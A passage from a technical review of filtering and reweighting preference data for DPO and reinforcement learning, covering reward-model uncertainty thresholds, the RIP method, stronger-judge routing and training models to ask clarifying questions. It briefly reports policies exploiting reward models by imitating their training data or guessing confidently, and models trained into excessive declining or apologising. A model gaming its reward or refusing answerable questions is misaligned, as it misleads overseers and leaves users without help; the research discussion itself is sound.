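A percentile cut can also filter training data for DPO. In each round of one experiment, a language model wrote several responses to each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model URM ranked them to form preference pairs, and training used only the half of the pairs with lower uncertainty. Training on all of URM's pairs could make the language model worse than before, but training on the filtered pairs gave better results than using a reward model designed to match that language model.

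Lou and colleagues explain that URM was not trained to match this language model, so many of the model's responses were out-of-distribution for URM. Deleting half the pairs may have worked well because so many scores were unreliable, and a better-matched reward model might need a much looser threshold. Training on a random half of the pairs would show how much of the improvement came from using fewer bad pairs.

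For reinforcement learning, Lou and colleagues kept every prompt and penalised responses whose uncertainty exceeded a fixed threshold. GPT-4 compared the trained model's responses with those of the starting model:

| Threshold | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | No training, because every response exceeds the threshold |
| 10 and 30 | Better than no penalty, but worse than a threshold of 50 |
| 50 | Highest win rate |
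| No penalty | 60.2% win rate |

The stricter thresholds did worse because fewer responses had acceptable uncertainty, which left less useful data to learn from. When most responses get the penalty, the easiest way to earn a higher reward may also be to write text that resembles the reward model's training data, whether or not people would prefer it. The accuracy curve would not have shown this drop in performance, because it reflects only errors among the scores that remain. A developer who relied on accuracy alone would probably have chosen too strict a threshold.

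The best threshold may also be higher than 50, since that was the highest value tested apart from no penalty at all.

The size of these thresholds suggests they had little to do with ambiguity. URM learned from five attributes, each rated on a five-point scale. Even if half the annotators gave the lowest rating and half the highest, the variance would be 4 per attribute, or 20 in total. If the thresholds use the same units, disagreement among annotators could not produce a value above 30 or 50. The most successful penalty would then have applied only to text that was very unfamiliar to the reward model, and an answer to the Giants question would not have been penalized.

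### The search for RIP's cut-offs

Yu and colleagues chose RIP's cut-offs by training models. They first filtered by one measure at a time and scored each resulting model by the average reward that ArmoRM gave its responses to validation prompts. The average without filtering was 0.183, and the table gives the gains in thousandths:

| Share of prompts kept | Highest rejected reward | Longest rejected response | Smallest reward gap |
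|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.7 | not tested |
| 75% | 1.0 | 0.4 | not tested |
| 50% | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 4.9 | 2.9 | not tested |
| 25% | 4.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

Filtering by length or reward gap helped most at a moderate cut-off, and the benefit fell as the cut-off became stricter. Keeping only the half of the data with the largest reward gaps made the model 3.1 thousandths worse than no filtering. Differences of a few tenths of a thousandth are probably noise.

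They then combined the three measures, trying cut-offs such as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each. The best combination used the median for all three and kept 4,538 of 20,000 prompts, or 23%. If the measures were independent, median cut-offs would have kept only 12.5%, so the measures overlap considerably. Some overlap is expected because a low reward for the rejected response also widens the gap. Filtering on length and rejected reward alone kept 6,762 prompts, and adding the gap removed only a third of those, rather than the half expected if it were independent of the other two.

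Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama on the filtered prompts with DPO. They compared RIP with a direct approach in which Llama 3.1-405B-Instruct judged the quality of each prompt, either with a yes-or-no decision or with a score. AlpacaEval2, Arena-Hard and WildBench are sets of user requests, and another language model grades the responses to them. The AlpacaEval2 figures are win rates adjusted for length.

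| Model and data | Filter | Prompts | AlpacaEval2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, WildChat | None | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| 8B, WildChat | 405B judge, yes or no | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| 8B, WildChat | 405B judge, score | 15,963 | 47.4 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| 8B, WildChat | RIP without the gap | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| 8B, WildChat | RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |
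| 70B, WildChat | None | 40,000 | 54.3 | 70.5 | 55.3 |
| 70B, WildChat | RIP | 17,725 | 67.7 | 82.9 | 58.8 |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | None | 10,161 | 25.2 | 26.8 | 37.1 |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | 405B judge, score | 5,376 | 27.8 | 29.5 | 37.2 |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | RIP | 5,081 | 34.6 | 35.0 | 39.5 |

RIP improved every result compared with no filtering, and the gains for the 70B model were large. Training on the same number of unfiltered prompts gave worse results, so the size of the dataset doesn't explain the gains.

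RIP's advantage over having a judge read the prompts is less consistent. RIP beat the yes-or-no judge by 12.3 points on AlpacaEval2, but the difference on Arena-Hard was 1.1 points, within the margin of error. On WildBench, RIP was 0.4 points ahead of the judge that gave scores. The yes-or-no judge kept about as many prompts as RIP, and its filtering lowered the AlpacaEval2 score but raised the Arena-Hard score, so the choice of benchmark strongly affects which filter looks better.

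The reward gap contributed little for the 8B model. Leaving it out lowered scores by 0.7 points on AlpacaEval2, 0.8 on Arena-Hard and 0.1 on WildBench, though the difference in the AlpacaEval2 win rate was larger, at 4.3 points, before adjusting for length. These results give little support to the idea that variation between responses indicates a bad prompt.

When the 70B experiment reused the 8B model's cut-offs, the filter kept 44% of the prompts instead of 23%. A stronger model's worst responses are probably better and longer, and the worst of 32 responses is less extreme than the worst of 64. The filter still worked well, but it was much looser than the setting the search had found to be best.

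On HelpSteer2, the final filter used only length, keeping the half of prompts whose rejected responses were at least 1,303 characters or tokens long. People had rated these responses, so this should have been the best test of whether rewards reveal bad prompts when reward model errors aren't a factor. But filtering by the human ratings or by the gap between them improved validation results less than half as much as filtering by length. The experiment supports removing pairs with short rejected responses, but provides little evidence about the other two measures.

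### Other explanations for RIP's gains

In the main experiments, ArmoRM ranked the responses, supplied two of the three filtering measures and selected the best training run. The filter may therefore tend to keep prompts that ArmoRM scores reliably, whether or not they are clearer. The final benchmarks used other judges, so the improvement isn't just an artefact of ArmoRM's preferences, but the filter could still have worked for reasons specific to ArmoRM.

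Yu and colleagues also tested RIP with the 405B model scoring the responses. RIP raised scores from 40.1 to 44.3 on AlpacaEval2, from 41.1 to 42.5 on Arena-Hard and from 42.5 to 43.9 on WildBench. The method therefore works with another source of rewards, although all three gains were less than half as large as with ArmoRM.

An independent reward model could provide a further check. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that one such model disagreed with a noticeable share of the preference labels in most task categories of public DPO datasets, and cites this as support for filtering by reward. But the disagreement doesn't show whether the model or the label is wrong, so people would still need to inspect a sample.

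RIP deletes prompts with poor rejected responses, which also raises the average quality of the rejected responses that remain. To separate this effect from that of removing prompts, Yu and colleagues kept all 20,000 prompts and replaced each worst response with one at the 25th percentile of reward. The AlpacaEval2 score barely changed, at 48.2, but Arena-Hard rose to 40.7 and WildBench to 44.5. Better rejected responses alone produced 54% of RIP's gain on Arena-Hard and 73% of its gain on WildBench.

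Another of their experiments suggests that the prompts themselves matter. Using the 8B model's responses to choose training prompts for the 70B model raised the larger model's scores from 54.3 to 64.5 on AlpacaEval2, from 70.5 to 76.7 on Arena-Hard and from 55.3 to 58.6 on WildBench. These gains are between half and nearly all of those from filtering with the 70B model's own responses, so a prompt's effect on one model carries over to another. That could be because the prompt is unclear, but a prompt that asks for a short answer would also get short responses from both models.

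Length is the hardest confound to remove. A dataset with many short rejected responses can teach a model that longer is better, and removing those pairs weakens this effect. After filtering, the average AlpacaEval2 response grew from 1,733 to 1,941 characters for models trained on HelpSteer2 but shrank slightly, from 2,134 to 2,048, for those trained on WildChat. The length cut therefore affected the models' style in different directions. A fairer test would match the lengths of rejected responses in the kept and deleted sets.

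### Filters that keep uncertain data

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite responses so that one quality, such as factual accuracy, becomes better or worse. It then keeps only the new response pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong, because those are the most informative for training. The full method averaged 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for an earlier robust training method, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

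Chen and colleagues keep prompts whose responses vary in reward, which is nearly the reverse of RIP's gap rule. They use a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. In its basic form, each response gets a training signal of

(its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If four responses to a prompt all score 0.7, every difference from the average is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If they score 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the model learns to favour the last two. Chen and colleagues also exclude prompts with a very high average reward, because the model has already mastered them, and those with a very low one, because the task may be impossible or the reference answer wrong. Their filtering reduced about 25,000 candidate prompts to about 7,000. They tried two training algorithms on these prompts, and one improved the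 model while the other made it worse.

Preference data can support the same approach. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) proposes selecting pairs that are difficult for the model, as indicated by a small gap between DPO's implicit rewards. It reports better results than selection by reward margin. The reward-based filter in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* removes the pairs with the lowest implicit reward gaps. The two rules conflict less than they seem to, because the lowest gaps are negative, which means the model prefers the rejected response. A gap just above 0 suggests a hard pair, while a strongly negative one may indicate a wrong label.

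Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) report the largest controlled comparison in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* They sorted five responses to each prompt by quality, then varied either the chosen or the rejected response while holding the other fixed. With the UltraFeedback dataset, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best available raised the AlpacaEval2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When they kept the best chosen response and varied the rejected one, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5, and the worst rejected responses gave the highest score. In another test, they kept the chosen responses identical and widened the reward gap, which added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

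These results may be compatible with RIP, even though RIP deletes prompts with poor rejected responses and large gaps, because Pan and colleagues changed only the responses and kept the prompts. A poor rejected response could be harmless in itself and still indicate a bad prompt. Yu and colleagues' single-measure tests fit this view. Filtering by the reward of the chosen response raised the validation score by at most 0.0010, compared with 0.0049 for the rejected response. This evidence is indirect, since ArmoRM produced both the rewards used for filtering and the validation scores.

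Whether to keep or delete an uncertain item depends mainly on whether its label is right. Chen and colleagues generate each document from a known structure, so they know the correct answer, and variation between responses mostly reflects skill that the model can improve. Srivastava and colleagues know which response they made worse. In both cases, uncertainty indicates something the model hasn't learned yet. If the uncertainty comes from an unclear prompt, there may be no response that is right for everyone, and more training can't supply the missing information.

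The Giants question shows what keeping such a prompt can do. If the readings are evenly split, the best reward gap is 0, so DPO would leave the balance between the two answers unchanged. With the earlier 60/40 split, the best gap is 0.32. DPO multiplies the log ratio of probabilities by β, so at the common setting of β = 0.1 the log odds of the football answer rise by 3.2. That multiplies the odds by about 25, and a model that used to give each answer half the time would now give the football answer 96% of the time. In this idealised case, the pairs with the highest aleatoric uncertainty are therefore nearly harmless, while a slight majority for one reading can make the model give that reading's answer almost every time.

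### Valuable prompts among the deleted ones

Liang and colleagues warn that a filter can discard an important prompt, such as one meant to reduce occupational discrimination in a model's responses, because an annotator ranked the responses wrongly. In one of their tests, the researchers had deliberately mislabeled 60% of the deleted pairs. They had not altered the other 40%, and deleting those pairs removed their prompts too.

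To recover such prompts, Liang and colleagues sample new responses to each one, pair them with the original responses and return the pair with the lowest loss to the training data. They measured the effect of each step with Mistral-7B, a language model, on UltraFeedback data with different amounts of artificial noise. The figures are win rates against an older OpenAI model:

| Training method | No added noise | 20% of labels changed | 40% of labels changed |
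|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-tolerant loss | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| With filtering | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| With filtering and recovered prompts | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

Without added noise, filtering gained only 0.2 points, and recovering the deleted prompts gained another 1.6. With 40% of the labels changed, filtering gained 1.7 points and recovery slightly reduced the win rate. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but we would expect this pattern if a filter deletes mostly good prompts from clean data and mostly bad pairs from noisy data.

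## Alternatives to deleting flagged prompts

A developer can keep an uncertain pair of responses but give it less weight, change when the model trains on it, or ask a better judge to compare the two. The developer can also keep the prompt and reward a different kind of response, such as a clarifying question.

### Giving uncertain pairs less weight

Lee and colleagues multiply the DPO loss of each pair by a weight C that falls as uncertainty rises:

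C = (e − U) / average of (e − U).

Here U is the exponential of balanced entropy, calculated with dropout, and e is about 2.72. Dividing by the average keeps the mean weight at 1. In a dataset of three pairs, the weights could be:

| U | e − U | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.72 | 1.94 |
| 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Real weights vary much less, because the formula for U can't give values above about 1.65. Even at that limit, a pair keeps 39% of the weight of a pair with a U of 0. If the three pairs that Lee and colleagues inspected were weighted as a group on their own, they would get weights of 0.89, 0.89 and 1.22. The largest would go to the pair in which the dataset prefers an insult to an apology. Lee and colleagues suggest also removing pairs for which the reward model prefers the rejected response, which would remove this one.

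Giving an ambiguous prompt a lower weight doesn't change which answer its labels favour. If 60% of annotators take "Giants" to mean the football team, their labels get the same weight as everyone else's, so the loss for that pair is still smallest at the same reward gap. The model moves towards that gap more slowly, and other pairs have more influence on the model.

GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the same model's answers before DPO. In the scores below, 100 means no overall improvement and 200 means a win on every question.

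| Model and preference data | Vicuna-Bench, DPO → weighted DPO | MT-Bench, DPO → weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, Anthropic-Helpful | 100.0 → 107.5 | 98.8 → 102.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B, Synthetic-GPT-J | 121.3 → 120.0 | 101.3 → 102.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B, OpenAI-Summarize | 105.0 → 115.0 | 99.4 → 99.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, Anthropic-Helpful | 103.8 → 111.3 | 104.4 → 105.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 146.3 → 160.0 | 117.5 → 116.3 |
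| Llama 2 13B, Dolly | 122.5 → 138.8 | 110.6 → 120.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, Anthropic-Helpful | 146.3 → 152.5 | 123.8 → 130.6 |

Weighting helped in six of the seven Vicuna-Bench comparisons and five of the seven on MT-Bench. Vicuna-Bench has only 80 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 9 points and few of the individual gains are strong evidence that weighting helps. GPT-4 also rated the Llama models' MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10, and weighting raised the average rating in one case (5.73 to 5.89) and slightly lowered it in the other two.

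Something other than the weights seems to have affected the scores for Synthetic-GPT-J. The reward model's uncertainty was very low on this dataset, so nearly all the weights should have been close to 1 and the two methods should have produced similar models. Yet in a direct comparison, the model trained with weighted DPO won 31 times and lost 17. The difference could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues also appear to have used different learning rate schedules for the two methods with Pythia 1.4B, which could explain part of it.

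### Ordering the data by uncertainty

Lee and colleagues also trained models on the same pairs in different orders. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, because the usual gradual decrease would have given later pairs less influence. Each cell below gives the average MT-Bench rating, then the Vicuna-Bench score against the model before DPO.

| Order | Llama 2 7B, Dolly | Llama 2 13B, Dolly | Llama 2 7B, Anthropic-Helpful |
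|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.73 / 146.3 | 6.23 / 122.5 | 5.76 / 146.3 |
| Epistemic, rising | 5.84 / 156.3 | 6.48 / 126.3 | 5.79 / 151.3 |
| Epistemic, falling | 5.93 / 128.8 | 6.21 / 137.5 | 5.64 / 105.0 |
| Aleatoric, rising | 5.76 / 160.0 | 6.24 / 136.3 | 5.78 / 152.5 |
| Aleatoric, falling | 5.74 / 117.5 | 6.60 / 138.8 | 5.69 / 133.8 |
| Balanced entropy, rising | 5.55 / 147.5 | 6.29 / 151.3 | 5.82 / 135.0 |
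| Balanced entropy, falling | 6.12 / 128.8 | 6.48 / 140.0 | 5.93 / 125.0 |

The best order depends on the benchmark. Ordering prompts by falling balanced entropy gave the highest MT-Bench rating in two of the three settings, but in both of those settings it did worse than random order on Vicuna-Bench. Lee and colleagues suggest that this order produces more answers with very high ratings, while ordering by rising aleatoric uncertainty improves answers generally, including weak ones.

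Only sorting by rising epistemic or rising aleatoric uncertainty beat random order on every measure, including pairwise comparisons on MT-Bench, which gives some support to training on the confident pairs first. But balanced entropy closely follows aleatoric uncertainty, at least on Anthropic-Helpful, so sorting by either should give similar results. On that dataset, however, rising aleatoric uncertainty scored 152.5 on Vicuna-Bench and rising balanced entropy only 135.0, so much of the variation in the table may be noise.

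Lee and colleagues found that one order of training pairs seriously damaged the model. Training started with the pairs for which the reward model agreed with the label, from the most to the least uncertain, and finished with those for which it disagreed. The resulting model answered many questions by apologising and claiming not to know. The last pairs probably included many labelling errors, so this result is better evidence about bad labels than about unclear prompts.

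### A variant for single responses

For datasets with one response per prompt, Lee and colleagues modified C-RLFT, a method that weights each training example by its source. Responses from a stronger model get a weight of 1.0 and those from a weaker model 0.1. The modified version adds up to 0.1 for certainty:

weight = source weight + 0.1 × (1 − U, rescaled to run from 0 to 1).

Certainty can raise the weight of a strong model's response by at most 10%, but it can double the weight of a weak model's response. The modified method scored 105.0 to 113.8 against C-RLFT on Vicuna-Bench in four tests, and 100.6 to 105.0 on MT-Bench.

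Despite these small gains, the method is not a good one for unclear prompts. Because U tends to be low for long single responses, two pages of invented code from a weak model could count for almost twice as much in training as one line asking for the missing function.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues keep uncertain pairs but don't rely on the reward model to compare the responses. Their Gaussian process reward model estimates how far each pair is from its training data. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons step by step before it names a winner or a tie. They compared this routing with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs:

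| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

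Sending 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs to the judge achieved 86% of the possible gain in accuracy. It took 609 seconds, compared with 1,113 seconds for judging every pair and 107 seconds for using the reward model alone.

Xu and colleagues then used routing during reinforcement learning. The trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard was 29.8% when 18.3% of comparisons were sent to the judge, compared with 28.1% without the judge and 28.5% with random routing. At the strictest threshold, random routing gave 26.5%, lower than using no judge, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

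The judge, DeepSeek-R1, helped most on questions with a right answer. On RM-Bench, routing 44.1% of pairs to it raised accuracy by 24 percentage points in both maths and code, but only 6 points in chat. DeepSeek-R1 can check a proof that is too hard for the reward model, but it can't determine which Giants team a user meant or how much someone wants to spend on a laptop if that information isn't in the prompt.

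If the judge called the football and baseball answers a tie, the reward gap would be set to 0 and training would favour neither. But language model judges often seem to pick a winner for such pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge using a common prompt picked a winner for 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed, about the same as the 73.1% for pairs on which they agreed. In HelpSteer2 the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%.

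Routing can then make the reward for an ambiguous prompt more extreme, because Xu and colleagues convert a win into a preference probability close to 1. A probability of 0.99 gives a reward gap of 4.6, even if the reward model had predicted a gap near 0. Xu and colleagues also suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators, who could at least mark a prompt as unclear.

### How models handle unclear prompts now

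Users will keep writing unclear prompts even if a developer deletes them all from the training data, and a model trained without them gets no practice at noticing a gap, asking about it or stating an assumption. Current models could already handle unclear requests much better. No published study appears to have compared how models trained with and without flagged prompts handle these requests, so how much harm deletion does is unknown.

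Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. They asked each model to answer the questions and, separately, to say whether each one was ambiguous. These are the results for five of the models, without supporting passages:

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions that led to a clarifying question |
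|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't act on it. The second claim is well supported, since no model asked for clarification on more than 5% of the ambiguous questions, and adding retrieved passages made clarifying questions even rarer. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. The first claim needs a caveat, because most of these models also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous.

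Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers, but they didn't test this. Most of the models they used are now old.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested five newer open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each with and without its main subject. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases, far more often than in the study by Su and Cardie, perhaps because a missing subject is easier to notice than a second possible meaning.

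The models attempted an answer in the other 471 cases. Only 27 of these answers (5.7%) stated an assumption about the missing subject or noted that context was missing. Sadi and colleagues found these 27 by searching for particular phrases, so they may have missed a few. Of the attempted answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. Wrong answers to the incomplete questions contained hedges such as "I think" about as often as wrong answers to the full questions (27.3% and 22.3%), so a user would have little warning that the model was guessing.

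Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, vary widely in how often they ask for clarification. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user questions during underspecified office tasks. GPT-5.2 used it in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. For the two models that used it, the first question came on average about halfway through the task, when an agent may already have acted on a wrong assumption.

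Even an agent that asks questions can easily miss some omissions. In *AM-Bench*, which includes models as recent as GPT-5.6, unclear or missing restrictions reduced compliance with the intended rules by 73 percentage points but task completion by only 2. *AM-Bench* estimates the value of clarification by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the average result for the fully specified task. By this estimate, clarification would recover much of the unfinished work but prevent few rule violations, probably because an agent has no reason to ask about a rule it has never seen.

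Answers to underspecified prompts can also look sound to anyone who doesn't know what the user wanted. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* found that research agents, including one built on GPT-5.4, covered less of what users needed when their questions left out details, but the share of cited documents that supported the agents' claims didn't fall significantly. The agents filled the gaps with assumptions from training and found good sources for answers to a slightly different question.

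### Rewarding answers that cover every reading

One use for flagged prompts is to teach a model to answer each plausible reading. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, train a model to list up to five readings of a question, each with its own answer. The training data need a set of valid answers for each question, but no written interpretations or clarifying questions. The reward depends on whether the question is ambiguous:

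- If there are several valid answers, the reward is recall, the share of valid answers that the model gives.
- If there is one valid answer, the reward is precision, the share of the model's answers that are valid.

| Question | Answers given | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The Giants and the playoffs | Football | 0.5 |
| The Giants and the playoffs | Football and baseball | 1 |
| The Giants and the playoffs | Football, baseball and a wrong one | 1 |
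| The capital of France | Paris | 1 |
| The capital of France | Paris and a wrong one | 0.5 |

The third row shows a weakness: on ambiguous questions, extra wrong answers cost nothing.

Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B, a small language model, with three ambiguous questions for every clear one. They tested it on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about passages of text, and on Ambrosia, a set of questions answered with database queries. They also tested the Ambrosia version on AmbiQT, another set of database questions, without further training. "Covered" is the share of ambiguous questions for which the model gave every valid answer, and precision is measured on clear questions.

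| Method | Abg-CoQA covered | Abg-CoQA precision | Ambrosia covered | Ambrosia precision | AmbiQT covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, 4B model | 45.5% | 40.6% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 9.3% |
| Instructions only, 235B model | 45.5% | 42.1% | 18.3% | 57.8% | 38.2% |
| Imitating example answers, 4B model | 20.3% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 74.7% | 9.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, 4B model | 61.0% | 40.7% | 74.1% | 74.7% | 49.1% |

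Reinforcement learning gave the best coverage on all three datasets, and the small model beat one almost sixty times its size that was only given instructions. The result on AmbiQT suggests that reinforcement learning taught the model something general about ambiguity and that imitating examples did not.

The drawback is that the trained model gives unnecessary answers to clear questions. On Abg-CoQA, it found the right answer to 90.9% of them, but only 40.7% of the answers it gave were valid, which implies more than two answers per clear question on average. Saparina and Lapata argue that offering too many readings is safer than silently choosing the wrong one, but users who ask mostly clear questions may find the extra answers tiresome.

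Three annotators also checked 172 of the trained model's reading-answer pairs. They judged that the reading fit the answer in about 90% of pairs on Abg-CoQA and 92% on Ambrosia. They didn't judge whether a user was likely to have meant that reading.

A reward model's uncertainty could be used to find prompts for this training, but people would still have to check each one and write the valid answers. The method suits ambiguous prompts with a few distinct readings better than the laptop prompt, which has too many possible budgets and purposes to cover, and it can't help with the missing function. In those cases a model should usually ask a question, or state its assumptions if a reasonable answer is possible.

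### Judges that mark down clarifying questions

Automated evaluation can discourage models from asking for clarification. Zhang and colleagues compared responses to underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out. A language model judge gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.94 to those that asked for clarification.

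Clarifying responses lost in five of six WildBench cases, which points the same way but is weak evidence on its own, because five or more losses out of six would happen 11% of the time by chance. The difference in scores isn't necessarily a bias, since an answer that covers both Giants teams saves the user a turn and may be better than a question. But a judge that prefers answers in general would also prefer a guess when no useful answer is possible, as with the missing function.

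Human raters can also mistakenly mark clarifying questions as wrong. The two raters in the study by Sadi and colleagues had instructions to count a request for clarification as declining to answer, but they marked many such requests as wrong. Sadi and colleagues later corrected 247 labels for replies that only asked for information or declined to answer, 238 of them for prompts with the subject missing. The raters' agreement on correctness had been high (a kappa of 0.85) because both made this mistake, so high agreement among annotators doesn't rule out a bias against clarifying questions.

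A reward model trained on such labels would learn the bias and could make it stronger. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied surface features that reward models overvalue, such as length and list formatting. These features correlated at 0.36 with trained models' preferences but at −0.12 with people's. The paper didn't study clarifying questions, but reward models could pick up a bias against them in the same way.

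Even a slight bias can have a large effect in training. Suppose a model asks for the missing function a third of the time, and the reward model scores the question 0.2 below a guess, which corresponds to only a 55% preference for the guess. If reinforcement learning reaches its theoretical optimum with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the odds of asking fall by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the model asks about 6% of the time.

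If the reward model prefers confident guesses to good clarifying questions, keeping flagged prompts without changing the reward can be worse than deleting them, because the policy learns to guess. Giving these prompts less weight would slow that learning, and a stronger judge with the same preference would not prevent it. Before keeping flagged prompts, a developer should check how the reward model scores both kinds of response.

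### Rewarding useful questions

Judging a clarifying question by the answer it leads to can reduce the bias. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), simulated users reply to the model's question, and annotators see the final answer before choosing between the question and a direct answer. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages unnecessary questions.

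Which response is preferred depends on how the developer combines these judgements. An annotator who thinks of football would get the right answer from either a direct football answer or a clarifying question, and would pick the direct answer. One who thinks of baseball would get the right answer only from the question. With the earlier 60/40 split, a simple vote would favour the football answer by 60 to 40, but counting how many annotators end up with the right answer would favour the question by 100 to 60.

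Another option is to add training pairs that contradict the bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did this for surface features by adding pairs in which the rejected response had the overvalued feature, which reduced average miscalibration by 6.9%. For unclear prompts, a developer could add pairs in which a specific clarifying question is preferred to a guess, along with clear versions of the same prompts in which the direct answer is preferred.

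The clear versions are needed because a model can also learn to ask too much. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained models to decline unanswerable questions and say what was missing. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model handled the unanswerable ones best, but its accuracy on the answerable ones dropped sharply. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses human labels to reward asking about ambiguous questions and penalize asking about clear ones. If a developer replaced those labels with a reward model's uncertainty, the trained model would learn to ask when it should answer, because many of the prompts the reward model flags are clear.

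A few good questions can recover most of what a user left out. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask about underspecified software problems needed an average of 3.0 questions per problem, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. The coding agent that received the answers solved 36.8% of the problems, which is 88% of its success rate with full descriptions. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) uses a measure that penalizes each extra turn in a conversation. K2-Think V2 scored badly because it took too many turns, despite a fairly high success rate, while GPT-4.1 came close to the best possible score. GPT-4.1 almost never asked a question in the study by Su and Cardie, so a model that rarely asks by default may still ask well when the task calls for it.
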